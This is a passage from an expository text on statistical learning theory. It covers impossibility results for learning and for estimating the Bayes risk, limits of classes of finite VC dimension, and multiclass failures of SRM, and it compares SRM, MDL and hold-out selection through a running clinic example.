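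In an exercise, Devroye and colleagues list assumptions about x that don't avoid the impossibility result. The result still holds if x is uniform between 0 and 1, because strips of equal width can replace the K values. It holds even if the probability of disease is an infinitely differentiable function of x, because smoothing the jumps between strips raises the Bayes risk only slightly above zero. With two measurements, it holds even if the patients with the disease fill a single convex region, because the K values can be placed on a circle. For any selection of them, the smallest convex region that contains the selected points and the centre leaves out all the others, so every labelling of the K points corresponds to some convex region.

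### One slow distribution for every sample size

The distribution in Theorem 7.1 changes with n. If the number of values K is fixed, even the Memorize rule eventually succeeds. With random labels, it errs on about half of the values it has not seen, so its risk falls to 0.05 after about 2.3K patients. The theorem is therefore compatible with a rule whose excess risk is at most C/n on every distribution, where C depends on the distribution.

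Theorem 7.2 shows that no learning rule has a convergence rate that holds for every distribution. For any learning rule and any decreasing sequence a_1, a_2, ... that tends to zero and starts no higher than 1/16, there is a single distribution with Bayes risk 0 on which the rule's expected risk is at least a_n at every sample size n. Thomas Cover proved a weaker version in 1968, for sequences that fall like a small power of 1/n and with the bound holding only at infinitely many n.

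The proof again uses a coin toss for each value of x, but x now ranges over the positive integers, with unequal probabilities p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ ...

1. Write T_n for the total probability of the numbers beyond n. Choose the p's so that T_n is at least 8a_n and also at least 32n·p_(n+1), which is possible for every sequence a_n. The numbers beyond n then carry eight times the risk we want to force, and no single one of them carries much of it.
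2. After n patients, the rule has seen at most n different numbers. The unseen ones have a total probability of at least T_n, since in the worst case the patients have used up the n most probable numbers.
3. On average the rule is wrong on half of this unseen probability, which is at least 4a_n. Because the probability is spread over many numbers, the chance that the rule is wrong on less than 2a_n of it is at most e^(−2n).
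4. These chances add up to less than 0.16 over all n. With probability at least 0.84, the risk is therefore at least 2a_n at every sample size at once. Some labelling does at least as badly as this average, and on it the expected risk is at least 0.84 × 2a_n, which exceeds a_n, for every n.

For example, the sequence a_n = 1/(16(1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ n))) starts at 1/16 and falls only to 1/32 at a billion patients and 1/48 at 10⁹⁹. For every way the clinic could set up SRM, there is a distribution with a perfect predictor on which SRM's expected risk stays above a_n. Such distributions are extreme. In the book's construction, half of the probability lies on the first 44 trillion numbers or more, and nothing suggests that a clinic would meet one like it. The theorem only shows that a guarantee for all distributions has to cover them.

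None of this contradicts the theorem that SRM is universally consistent. The statements differ in the order in which one makes the choices.

| Statement | Order of the choices |
|---|---|
| Universal consistency | the rule; then any distribution and any ε; then a sample size that is large enough |
| Theorem 7.1 | the rule and a sample size; then a distribution that is bad at that size |
| Theorem 7.2 | the rule and a speed; then one distribution on which the rule is slower at every size |

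With K equally likely values, for instance, a large enough sample suffices for any fixed K, but no sample size works for all K.

There is also no best rule among the consistent ones. Another exercise in the book shows that for every learning rule, some universally consistent rule has a strictly lower expected risk on some distribution, at every sample size.

### Estimating the Bayes risk

A clinic that cannot be sure of reaching the Bayes risk L* might still want to estimate it. If L* were 0.18, there would be no point in looking for a better classifier than the single interval. But by Theorem 8.5, for every n, every method of estimating L* from n examples and every ε > 0, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least 1/4 − ε on average.

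The proof compares two situations, both with m equally likely values of x. With fresh labels, a separate fair coin toss decides each patient's label, so no predictor can do better than guessing and L* = 1/2. With fixed labels, one fair toss per value decides the label of every patient with that value, so L* = 0. If no two patients in the sample share a value, the sample in both situations consists of n different values labelled by independent fair coin tosses, so the estimate has the same distribution in both. An estimate v has error |v − 1/2| with fresh labels and |v| with fixed labels. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so they average at least 1/4. The expected error, averaged over the two situations, is therefore at least a quarter of the probability that no value repeats, and in at least one situation the expected error must be that large.

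With 1,000 patients and 100 million possible values, the probability that no value repeats is 0.995, so the lower bound is about 0.249. No such bound can exceed 1/4, because the Bayes risk lies between 0 and 1/2 and an estimator that ignores the data and always answers 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4. In the worst case, using the data can barely improve on this answer.

The clinic can use repeated values to tell whether the labels are fixed or fresh. With 100,000 patients, about 50 pairs will share a value. All the pairs agree if the labels are fixed, and about half of them disagree if the labels are fresh. If the labels are fixed, the clinic would know that a perfect predictor exists but have no way of finding it. It has seen only a thousandth of the values, so its own predictor still errs almost half the time.

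Practitioners often estimate the Bayes error L* by the measured error of some consistent rule. Devroye and colleagues raise two objections. First, anyone comparing their own rule's error with L* learns nothing if they use the same number for both. Second, by Theorem 7.2, the error of a consistent rule may approach L* arbitrarily slowly.

A more promising way to bound L* from below uses the rule that copies the label of the nearest recorded patient. Cover and Peter Hart showed in the 1960s that, with unlimited data, this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible one, so half of its limiting error is a lower bound on L*. But the clinic would have to estimate the limiting error, and Devroye and colleagues extend the bound of 1/4 to those estimates too. On the billion strips with fixed labels, the rule errs about half the time at 10,000 patients. Halving this gives 0.25, although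 L* is 0.

### Certifying a low risk and certifying the lowest risk

The clinic can certify an upper limit on its predictor's true risk with either SRM's computable bound or a held-out test set. To certify that the predictor is close to optimal, it would also need a lower limit on L*. The construction behind Theorem 8.5 shows that, in general, the clinic cannot certify a lower limit above zero.

In the clinic's original problem, L* = 0.10 and the best predictor uses two intervals. Suppose there are a million patients. We can construct a second problem by dividing the line into 10¹⁵ strips and drawing one permanent label for each strip, which is 1 with probability 0.9 in the two disease regions and with probability 0.1 elsewhere. All patients in a strip then have the same label, so L* = 0. But the probability that any two of the million patients share a strip is only 0.0005, and if none do,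 the samples from the two problems have the same distribution.

Suppose a method that can output positive lower bounds on L* is wrong at most 5% of the time under every distribution. On the fixed strips L* is 0, so any such bound is wrong and the method outputs one at most 5% of the time. On the original problem it can therefore output one at most 5.05% of the time, although the Bayes risk there is 0.10. The argument works for any distribution in which x varies continuously, because the strips can always be cut thinner.

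With a million patients and the penalty of Devroye and colleagues, SRM certifies that the two-interval rule has a risk of at most about 0.154. The rule is almost exactly optimal, but this certificate guarantees only that its excess risk is also at most about 0.154. Better penalties would lower both bounds, but no method could certify an excess below 0.10, because that is the rule's excess on the fixed strips. A certificate does show that a predictor is near-optimal when the certified risk is close to zero. If the clinic can show that its rule errs at most 3% of the time, the rule is within 0.03 of optimal whatever L* is.

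The same impossibility result holds for estimating the lowest risk in the superclass, provided the superclass has infinite VC dimension. Such a superclass shatters sets of every size, so we can choose m points that it shatters and make them equally likely. With fixed labels, some member of the superclass reproduces the labelling exactly, so the lowest risk is 0. With fresh labels, every predictor errs half the time, so the lowest risk is 1/2. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and no estimate of the lowest risk in the superclass has an expected error below 1/4 for all distributions.

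For such a superclass, the argument of Blumer and colleagues from an earlier section also rules out any guarantee, valid for all distributions, of coming close to the best predictor. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* that the same holds for the distance to the Bayes risk. In a class of finite VC dimension d, however, the lowest empirical risk is within about √(d/n) of the lowest true risk, by uniform convergence. Given the usual measurability condition, the lowest risk in a class can therefore be estimated to any accuracy, at a sample size fixed in advance, exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

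SRM's superclass lies between these cases, because the sample gives useful lower limits on the risk for only the first few classes. With a million patients and the same penalties, the lower limit is already zero at nine intervals.

### What classes of finite VC dimension leave out

The limits on learning also imply limits on approximation. By Theorem 18.4, for every class of finite VC dimension and every ε > 0, there is a distribution on which the risk of the best predictor in the class exceeds L* by more than 1/2 − ε.

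The proof uses only Theorem 7.1. Suppose the risk of the best member of the class were always within 1/2 − ε of the Bayes risk. ERM's risk can be made arbitrarily close to that of the best member with a sample size that is the same for every distribution. ERM's risk would then exceed the Bayes risk by at most slightly more than 1/2 − ε on every distribution. Theorem 7.1 gives a distribution on which the excess is larger, contradicting the assumption.

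Unions of at most two intervals can label a million points in about 4 × 10²² ways, out of 2^1,000,000 (roughly 10^301,030) possible labellings. If coin tosses determine the labels, then by Hoeffding's inequality each of those 4 × 10²² labellings matches them on at least 51% of the points with probability at most e^(−200). By the union bound, the probability that any two-interval rule reaches 51% agreement is below 10⁻⁶⁴.

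Some sequences of classes, such as finite unions of intervals, can approximate every predictor, but no sequence of classes of finite VC dimension does so at a guaranteed rate (Theorem 18.5). For any such sequence and any numbers a_k that tend to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the approximation error of H_k exceeds a_k for every k from some point on. Suppose this were false. For each class H_k there is a sample size n_k, the same for all distributions, at which the estimation term in SRM's oracle inequality is at most a_k. On every distribution, SRM's excess risk would then be at most 2a_k at infinitely many of the sizes n_k, which contradicts Theorem 7.2 applied to a sequence that tends to zero slowly enough.

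Theorem 18.6 is the result mentioned earlier that no countable union of classes of finite VC dimension contains every predictor on the line, or even every predictor on the positive whole numbers. If such a union existed, then for every distribution, one of the classes would contain a Bayes classifier. SRM's excess risk would then be at most √(log n / n) times a constant that depends on the distribution, which is below n^(−1/4)/16 for large n. But Theorem 7.2, applied to SRM, gives a distribution with Bayes risk 0 on which SRM's expected risk is at least n^(−1/4)/16 at every n.

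A short direct argument also shows that the union of a sequence of classes with finite VC dimension never contains every predictor on the whole numbers. Given classes H_1, H_2, ... with finite VC dimensions V_1, V_2, ..., we can divide the whole numbers into consecutive blocks, with V_k + 1 numbers in block k. The class H_k cannot shatter block k, so there is a labelling of that block that no member of H_k produces. Together, these labellings define a predictor on all the whole numbers. For each k, it differs from every member of H_k somewhere in block k, so it belongs to none of the classes.

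SRM's consistency survives because it requires only that the classes approximate every predictor.

### Assumptions that restore a rate

Devroye and colleagues write of their results that "the Bayes error is too difficult a target to shoot at". Restricting the distributions makes it possible to converge to the Bayes error at a known rate, and three kinds of restriction are common.

The most direct way to obtain a convergence rate is to assume that a Bayes classifier belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension d. ERM in that class then has an excess risk of order √(d/n) for sample size n. By Theorem 18.3, SRM converges nearly as fast if some class in the structure contains a Bayes classifier.

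Another option is to assume that the probability of disease changes by at most c per unit of x. This limit on the slope is necessary, since the rounded strips show that smoothness alone is not enough. An exercise in the book proposes suitable classes, where H_j contains the predictors that are constant on each of j equal cells and has VC dimension j. If the best constant prediction for a cell is wrong at some point, the probability of disease crosses 1/2 somewhere in that cell, so at the point of the mistake it is within c/j of 1/2. The mistake therefore raises the probability of error there by at most 2c/j, which limits the approximation error to 2c/j. Putting this into SRM's oracle inequality and choosing the best j gives an excess risk of order (c log n / n)^(1/3). SRM achieves this rate without using c, but the clinic needs c to calculate how close its risk is guaranteed to be to the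 best possible.

Low noise is the third restriction, studied by Alexandre Tsybakov and Pascal Massart among others. In its simplest form, the probability of disease is never close to 1/2. If it always differs from 1/2 by at least γ/2, then a predictor that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share s of patients has an excess risk of at least γs. A predictor with a small excess risk must therefore agree with the Bayes classifier on most patients, so the difference between their empirical risks has a small variance and reveals the better one sooner. Bernstein's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that takes variance into account, turns this into numbers. If a class of N predictors contains a Bayes classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

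(2/γ + 4/3) · ln(N/δ) / n.

In the clinic's problem, γ is 0.8. For two intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.01, about 1,400 patients are enough to come within 0.05 of the Bayes risk with probability 0.95. The union bound without the noise assumption gives about 15,000. The excess risk also shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

However, the clinic cannot confirm any of the three assumptions from its data. The problem with 10¹⁵ fixed strips produces samples that look the same as those from the original problem, but no rule with two intervals is a Bayes classifier for it, and the probability of disease jumps between 0 and 1 from one strip to the next. The low-noise condition cannot be checked either, because fixed labels satisfy it perfectly and fresh coin tosses violate it as badly as possible, yet the two look alike until a value repeats. Devroye and colleagues conclude that theorems that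 rely on such conditions "have little practical value" if the training data are the only source of information. This seems too strong for a clinic that knows something about the disease. A doctor may have good medical reasons, independent of the sample, to assume that risk rises gradually with blood pressure.

Data can refute some assumptions. With 10,000 patients, the bounds from earlier sections together imply that the best single interval has a risk of at least 0.166 and a fitted pair of intervals has a risk of at most about 0.14, so a single interval can't be the Bayes classifier. No sample could show in the same way that two intervals are enough.

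Learning is easier when the best predictor in the class has low risk. Devroye and Lugosi prove that if this lowest risk is a fixed number L between 0 and 1/2, every rule has a worst-case excess risk of order at least √(LV/n) for large n, where V is the VC dimension. This bound shrinks with L, and if L = 0 the order is V/n. We can confirm that L is low, because a certified upper bound on the risk of any predictor in the class is also an upper bound on L.

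### Wolpert's average over all labellings

Results like Theorem 7.1 are often called "no free lunch" theorems, but the name comes from work by David Wolpert, whose 1996 theorem for learning algorithms makes a different claim. In its simplest form, x takes finitely many values, each with a fixed label, and only a predictor's errors on values outside the sample count. Every learning rule then has the same error rate when averaged equally over all possible labellings, and with two labels that rate is 1/2.

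The proof pairs each labelling that fits the sample with the one that has the same labels on the sampled values and the opposite label everywhere else. Any rule's error rates on the unseen values under the two labellings add up to 1, so its average error rate over all labellings that fit the sample is 1/2. For example, if three values exist and the sample shows the label 0 for the first two, the labellings 000 and 001 both remain. A rule that prefers the simpler pattern is right about only one of them, as is a rule that prefers the more complicated pattern.

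This differs from Theorem 7.1 in three ways:

- Wolpert's theorem compares rules and finds them equal on average. Theorem 7.1 compares nothing, and says of each rule separately that some distribution defeats it.
- Wolpert's conclusion depends on giving all labellings equal weight. Theorem 7.1 also uses such an average in its proof, but its conclusion that a bad distribution exists holds whatever weights anyone prefers.
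- Wolpert leaves out the values in the sample, whereas true risk includes them. If the clinic's device reports only five values, 10,000 patients will normally cover all of them, and there is nothing left for Wolpert's theorem to apply to.

Giving every labelling equal weight is a strong assumption. Among the 10^301,030 labellings of a million values, the 4 × 10²² that two intervals can produce have almost no effect on the average, and nearly all the rest look like sequences of coin tosses. If labellings with at most two intervals had half of the total weight, SRM would on average do better than a rule that fits the sample and predicts the opposite of SRM everywhere else.

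SRM's oracle inequality is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because it holds for each labelling separately. It guarantees little for a typical random labelling, since every simple predictor errs about half the time, but it guarantees low risk for a labelling described by two intervals once the sample is large enough. This difference disappears in the average over labellings, where slightly lower errors on a vast number of labellings can offset a high error on a few.

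### More than two labels

The obstacles so far arise because the sample holds too little information about the distribution. With more than two labels, another obstacle affects SRM even on problems that other rules learn easily.

With two labels, ERM learns every PAC learnable class, and any rule that learns it can be replaced by one that returns a member of the class. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that this fails when the number of labels is unlimited. Suppose a town has d houses and half have contaminated water. The label of a clean house is "clean", and the label of a contaminated house is the complete list of contaminated houses. One rule predicts "clean" everywhere until a list appears in the sample, and after that it labels every house correctly. If each record comes from a contaminated house with probability α, a sample of n records contains no list with probability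 (1 − α)^n. The rule needs only about ln(1/δ)/ε records to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the town is.

A rule that must return a member of the class has to declare exactly half of the houses contaminated. Suppose the town has 20,000 houses and all records come from clean ones. After 100 records, the rule still has to choose 10,000 houses to declare contaminated, with almost no information about which. On average it will include nearly half of the clean ones, for a risk of about 0.497. Combining towns of every size in one class, with labels that also name the town, gives a class that is learnable, but not by any rule that returns one of its members. SRM always returns a member of the class, so it cannot learn this class with any penalty.

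Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning*, looked for the smallest change to SRM that would let it learn every learnable problem of this kind. They write ordinary SRM as minimising L_S(h) + ψ(h), where ψ is a score fixed in advance for each predictor h, and consider two extensions. A local regulariser ψ(h, x) may also depend on the point x to be labelled, so the rule can use different predictors at different points, and the combined predictor need not belong to the class. An unsupervised local regulariser may depend on x and also on the x-values in the sample, but not on their labels.

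A problem is learnable exactly when some unsupervised local regulariser learns it, and some such regulariser also achieves the lowest possible error in the transductive model. In this model, an adversary picks n points and a labelling from the class, and the learner must predict one label, chosen at random, after seeing all the others. When the labels come from a member of the class, the sample sizes needed in this model and in PAC learning differ by at most logarithmic factors.

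It took longer to settle whether the simpler local regularisers are enough. The same paper states that they are not, but *Open Problem* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2024), a separate note from the same conference, presents the question as unresolved and gives a class that might be a counterexample. *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners* (Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi, 2025) gives a learnable class that no local regulariser learns in the transductive model. The question remained open for PAC learning, where an error at one hidden point may not matter because the point may have negligible probability. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, 2026) settled it with another counterexample.

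Each x in Hou's class is the full table of results of a tournament in which q players all play each other once, without draws. The unknown rule is a pair of players, and the label is the winner of their match. The class is easy to learn because two different labels identify the pair, and if only one name has appeared, the learner can predict that name every time. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 tournaments are enough, however many players there are.

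A local regulariser has to rank all the pairs separately for each tournament x, before it sees the sample. The learner then discards the pairs that do not fit the sample and predicts the winner of the match between the two players in the highest-ranked remaining pair. Suppose the true pair is Ann and Bob, and the distribution contains only tournaments in which Ann beat Bob, so that every label is "Ann". Another pair, such as Ann and Carl, survives n tournaments only if Ann beat Carl in all of them, which has probability 2^(−n). With about 2^n players, a few wrong pairs are likely to survive. The prediction for a new tournament is wrong if the highest-ranked survivor is one of these pairs and Ann lost the match between its two players.

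To be safe against this, the ranking for each tournament would have to place every player's wins above that player's losses. This is impossible if Ann beat Bob, Bob beat Carl and Carl beat Ann, because Ann's win over Bob would have to rank above her loss to Carl, Carl's win over Ann above his loss to Bob, and Bob's win over Carl above his loss to Ann, which is circular. In a random tournament, on average a quarter of all triples of players form such a circle. Hou shows that the resulting errors do not vanish. For every local regulariser, there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which some distribution gives a true risk above 0.0038 with probability greater than 0.0019. These numbers are small, but PAC learning requires both to fall below any chosen level as the sample grows.

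The failure comes from fixing the order of preference before seeing the sample. The proofs of SRM's guarantees for two labels rely on the same requirement. Neither a lack of data nor slow convergence on odd distributions explains the failure, since the simple learner needs only 74 examples for the accuracy above. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, 2023) determines, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible convergence rates on fixed distributions for every class with countably many labels, but those are rates for the best learning rule of any kind.

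## Tests on artificial problems where the lowest risk is known

The clinic cannot measure how far its predictor is from the best possible one, because no method can reliably estimate the Bayes risk from a sample. An experimenter who generates the data can measure this gap. If a program draws x uniformly from the line, labels it by a known rule and flips a known share of the labels, that share is the Bayes risk, and the experimenter can compute the true risk of every predictor exactly. Such a test covers only the distributions that the experimenter chose, but it shows how large the excess risk is at ordinary sample sizes, where the bounds of the earlier sections are often too loose to be useful.

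### Three ways to choose the number of intervals

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) uses a version of the interval problem. The target rule divides the line into 100 segments of equal width with alternating labels. Noise flips each label with probability q, set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The class H_d contains the rules that switch label at most d times, and its VC dimension is about d. The target rule switches about 100 times. The samples had up to 3,000 examples at q = 0.2 and up to 6,500 at the other noise rates, and each plotted result is an average over ten samples.

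A fast algorithm finds the exact ERM predictor in every class, so all three methods choose from the same kind of list. They differ in how they choose:

- Guaranteed risk minimisation (GRM) is Vapnik's form of SRM. It adds to the empirical risk L_S the penalty (d/n)(1 + √(1 + L_S·n/d)), which is of order √(d/n) when the empirical risk is well above zero and of order d/n when it is close to zero. Vapnik's original penalty also has a logarithmic factor, which Kearns and colleagues dropped because it made the method uncompetitive.
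- Minimum description length (MDL), a principle due to Jorma Rissanen, picks the predictor that allows the shortest description of the labels. The description consists of the positions of the switches and a list of the examples that the predictor gets wrong. Per example, its length is about H(d/n) + H(L_S) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy.
- Hold-out selection, which the paper calls cross-validation, fits a predictor in each class on 90% of the sample and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other 10%.

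The paper measures error as the fraction e of the line on which a predictor disagrees with the target. The true risk is then q + (1 − 2q)e, and the excess risk is (1 − 2q)e. The results for the three methods at q = 0.2 are below.

| Examples | GRM | MDL | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 1,000 | too few switches, highest error | fits every noisy label, lowest error | in between |
| about 1,000 to 2,500 | reaches 100 switches at about 1,500, lowest error | still fits every label, error stuck near 0.20 | in between |
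| above about 2,500 | stays at 100 | drops to 100 and matches GRM | fluctuates around 100, slightly higher error |

Fitting the noise can give a lower error than GRM when the sample is small. With 500 examples, GRM chooses about 40 switches, or 20 intervals. These can pick out at most 20 of the 50 segments with label 1, so the predictor disagrees with the target on at least about 30% of the line. A rule that reproduces every noisy label is wrong wherever the nearest label is wrong, which at this sample size is roughly a quarter of the line. By 1,500 examples GRM has found the right complexity, while MDL disagrees with the target on 0.20 of the line, which gives it a true risk of 0.32 against a Bayes risk of 0.20.

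MDL's long delay arises because, on smaller samples, fitting every label gives a shorter description than using the true 100 switches. Fitting every label takes about 2q(1 − q)n + (1 − 2q)²·100 switches, which is 676 for 2,000 examples. By the paper's approximation, that description takes about 1,850 bits, and the description with the true 100 switches takes about 2,020. With 4,000 examples, fitting every label takes about 3,660 bits and using the true 100 switches takes about 3,560. More noise lengthens the delay. At q = 0.4, MDL was still fitting every label with 15,000 examples, and by the same approximation it would continue to do so until roughly 35,000. Without noise, all three methods quickly settled on the right number of switches.

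Changing the size of the penalty shifted the poor performance to other sample sizes. When Kearns and colleagues halved GRM's penalty, it did better on small samples, but then fitted noise at larger ones and needed more examples than MDL to return to 100 switches. When they raised MDL's penalty by a quarter, it chose no switches until it had nearly 2,000 examples.

Each additional correct interval lowers the true risk by only 0.006, so SRM with the full-strength penalty of Devroye and colleagues would stay with a single interval until about 380,000 examples, whereas GRM needed 1,500. But nobody has derived GRM's penalty, which omits the logarithm, as a bound for all distributions.

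MDL's poor results depend partly on the code used. Viswanathan, Wallace, Dowe and Korb argued in 1999 that this code ignores how precisely one needs to state the position of a switch. They proposed another code for the same problem, and with it a closely related method, minimum message length, apparently did quite well. Kearns and colleagues had themselves called their rule only one instance of MDL.

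### What a penalty cannot distinguish

Kearns and colleagues also proved an upper bound for every rule that scores a class by some increasing function of its empirical risk and its complexity d/n. Without noise, the true risk of the chosen predictor is at most the sum of two terms. One tends to the lowest risk in the superclass as the sample grows. The other is

2√((d ln(2en/d) + ln(9n/δ)) / n),

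where d is the complexity that the rule picked. If the rule keeps d small compared with n, the bound shows that it is consistent. If d grows in proportion to n, as with MDL during its delay, the bound says nothing. For 676 switches and 2,000 examples the second term is about 1.9. (With noise, a similar bound holds with larger constants.)

They prove that for every sample size n there are two problems such that every rule of this kind does worse than the best available predictor by a constant amount on at least one of them. Hold-out selection does well on both.

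In problem A, the true label is 0 everywhere on the line and noise flips a fifth of the labels, so the best complexity is zero switches. But each additional pair of switches lets ERM fit at least one more flipped label, and the empirical risk falls steadily until it reaches zero at about 0.32n switches.

In problem B, each input is a long string of bits. A parity rule answers 1 if an odd number of the bits it uses are 1. The target is the parity rule that uses the first n/2 bits, and H_d contains the parity rules that use only the first d bits. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a rule that uses fewer than n/2 bits is no better than guessing. At d = n/2, ERM finds the target. Kearns and colleagues also include easy inputs on which all the rules agree, and this keeps the empirical risk in B below some level a at every complexity.

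If a penalty rule solves B, it gives zero empirical risk at complexity n/2 a lower score than it gives any lower complexity in B. In A, the empirical risk at low complexities is above a, so the scores there are at least as high as in B. Since A also reaches zero empirical risk by complexity n/2, the rule gives that complexity a lower score than all the low ones and fits the noise. With a = 0.08, the chosen predictor therefore disagrees with the best one on about 8% of inputs in at least one of the problems.

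Hold-out selection avoids this because its errors on fresh examples rise with complexity in A and drop at n/2 bits in B. The theorem covers SRM with any penalty that depends only on complexity and sample size, so it doesn't cover the penalties of Bartlett and colleagues or Koltchinskii, which are computed from the sample itself. The paper acknowledges that the two problems had to be tuned to the sample size and that parity rules may be untypical of problems in practice.

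### The guarantee for hold-out selection

The proof that hold-out selection works uses only the tools of the finite-class bound. Fit one predictor in each of K classes on the first n − m examples, and keep the other m for testing. The K predictors are fixed before anyone looks at the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of every one of them is within √(ln(2K/δ)/2m) of its true risk. The predictor with the lowest test error, ĥ, therefore satisfies

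L(ĥ) ≤ (lowest true risk among the K fitted predictors) + 2√(ln(2K/δ)/2m).

This oracle inequality does not depend on the simplicity of the classes. They need neither finite VC dimension nor weights, their order doesn't matter, and their number enters only through a logarithm. If the classes do have finite VC dimension, uniform convergence also limits how far each fitted predictor's risk is above the best in its class. Hold-out selection then satisfies SRM's oracle inequality with n − m in place of n, plus the test term. To that extent, Sterkenburg is right to suspect that cross-validation might match SRM's guarantees without trading fit against simplicity, although each predictor is still fitted within a restricted class.

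Suppose the clinic uses half of its 10,000 patients as the test set and chooses among 100 classes. For δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.058. ERM with two intervals has a true risk of about 0.10 after training on 5,000 patients, so the chosen predictor's risk is at most about 0.16. This rules out a single interval, whose risk is at least 0.18. SRM with the distribution-free penalty selects a single interval at this sample size. Allowing all 2,500 classes that could improve the fit to 5,000 patients would raise the last term only to 0.068. If the chosen predictor's test error is 0.10, the clinic can also certify that its true risk is at most 0.13.

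Hold-out selection leaves fewer examples for fitting. Kearns and colleagues show that hold-out selection on n examples, with m of them held out, does nearly as well as any other method of choosing among the classes would do on n − m examples. Losing m examples is usually harmless, but it can matter. If a parity rule depends on 9,500 bits, 10,000 noiseless examples determine it, but 9,000 leave at least 500 bits undetermined. A method that fits on the whole sample could reach a risk of zero, whereas one that holds out a tenth of it would do about as well as random guessing.

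People often use k-fold cross-validation, which splits the sample into k parts, tests on each in turn and averages the results. Kearns and colleagues could not extend their proof to it, because the tests are no longer independent. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* gives bounds for both methods in terms of the VC dimension. It treats reaching a low risk separately from finding the right class. Finding the right class depends on the gap between the lowest risk in the best class and in the next best, because the estimates have to be accurate enough to tell the two apart. In the clinic's problem, this gap between one interval and two is 0.08, but the clinic doesn't know it, so no sample size chosen in advance ensures that it finds the right class. The paper also quotes a remark from Pascal Massart's textbook that it may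 seem disappointing that such a crude method works so well.

### How often the chosen complexity is the best one

Klęsk (2010), in *Probabilities of Discrepancy Between Minima of Cross-Validation, Vapnik Bounds and True Risks*, counted how often cross-validation finds the best class. The task was to predict a number from two inputs, scored by squared error, and noise made the lowest possible risk 0.01. Each class contained sums of a fixed number of bell-shaped functions. The number differed between classes, going from 10 to 250, 310 or 330 in steps of 20, 30 or 40. The samples had 250 or 500 examples, and Klęsk ran each of the eight settings 100 times.

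| Distance between the two choices | Cross-validation and the true optimum | SRM and cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24–54% of runs | 18–26% |
| at most one class | 54–89% | 45–77% |
| at most two classes | 88–100% | 75–90% |

Only the middle column measures distance from the true optimum. Klęsk compares SRM's choice only with cross-validation's, not with the true risk, because the bound yields no credible probability distribution for the true risk. Cross-validation is itself often one or two classes off, so the table doesn't show how often SRM finds the best class. Klęsk notes that SRM usually chooses too simple a class on small samples, as GRM did on the interval problem.

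Missing the best class matters less if neighbouring classes have nearly the same risk. In one example with 250 data points, the fitted sum of 130 functions had a true risk of 0.058, compared with 0.144 for 30 functions and 0.257 for 230. These differences are large, but both of the worse choices are 100 functions away from the better one, whereas two steps in the structure cover 40 to 80 functions. Even the risk of 0.058 is nearly six times the lowest possible. Much of the gap between these predictors and the best one is due to a lack of data, which no choice of class can fix.

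### A problem that some methods never solve

MDL eventually recovered on the interval problem. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a problem on which MDL never recovers, however many examples it gets, even though the best predictor is on its list from the start. The example can be restated in terms of the clinic.

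1. Suppose the clinic has an endless list of laboratory tests, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with a yes/no result. Predictor h_j simply repeats the result of test j. Half of all patients have the disease.
2. Test 0 is wrong for 20% of patients, chosen at random.
3. For the other tests, 60% of patients are hard and 40% are easy. For an easy patient, every one of these tests is right. For a hard patient, each test gives the result of its own fair coin toss. Each of them is therefore wrong for 30% of patients.
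4. The lowest risk in the superclass is thus 0.20, and h_0 attains it. All the other predictors have a risk of 0.30.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 patients, about 600 of them hard. A given test gets all the hard patients right by luck with probability 2^(−600), so among the first 2^600 tests or so, about one will get every patient in the sample right.

With weights that decline slowly along the list, MDL needs about 620 bits to name the lucky test, which has no errors to describe. Naming test 0 takes one bit if it has half of the total weight, but describing which 200 of the 1,000 patients it gets wrong takes another 717. MDL picks the lucky test because its description is shorter, even though its risk on new patients is 0.30. More data do not help, because the lucky test's name grows by 0.6 bits per patient and the error list of test 0 grows by H(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits per patient. With more patients,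 a different test will be the lucky one, but it will always be a bad test.

SRM, in the form with a description-length penalty and δ = 1/n, makes the right choice on the same data.

| Patients | Criterion | Test 0 | Lucky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MDL, total bits | 718 | 620 |
| 1,000 | SRM, empirical risk plus penalty | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | MDL, total bits | 7,210 | 6,030 |
| 10,000 | SRM, empirical risk plus penalty | 0.22 | 0.46 |

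The two criteria penalise a name of b bits differently. MDL adds b/n per patient, on a scale where each error of test 0 counts as 3.6 bits, so the lucky test's 620 bits are equivalent to about 170 errors, fewer than the 200 that test 0 makes. SRM adds √(b ln 2 / 2n), which for the same name is equivalent to about 460 errors. The larger penalty is appropriate when the labels are noisy, because the empirical risk of the luckiest of 2^b predictors may then differ from its true risk by about √(b/n). A penalty of order b/n is enough if the labels are perfect, as in the compression theorem of Blumer and colleagues, or if the probability model behind the code is correct.

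The model in this problem is misspecified, meaning that the model class does not contain the process that generated the data. MDL's code for the errors assumes that the chosen predictor errs with the same probability for every patient, independently of everything else about the patient. But the other tests carry information that h_0 ignores. If they all agree, the patient is easy and their common result is right. A predictor that uses this errs only for hard patients on whom test 0 is wrong, so the Bayes risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. MDL can fail even when no predictor outside the class is better. In a variant where test 0 is always right for easy patients and wrong for a third of the hard ones, h_0 is itself a Bayes classifier and the only false assumption is that the noise is the same for everyone, but MDL still picks a lucky test.

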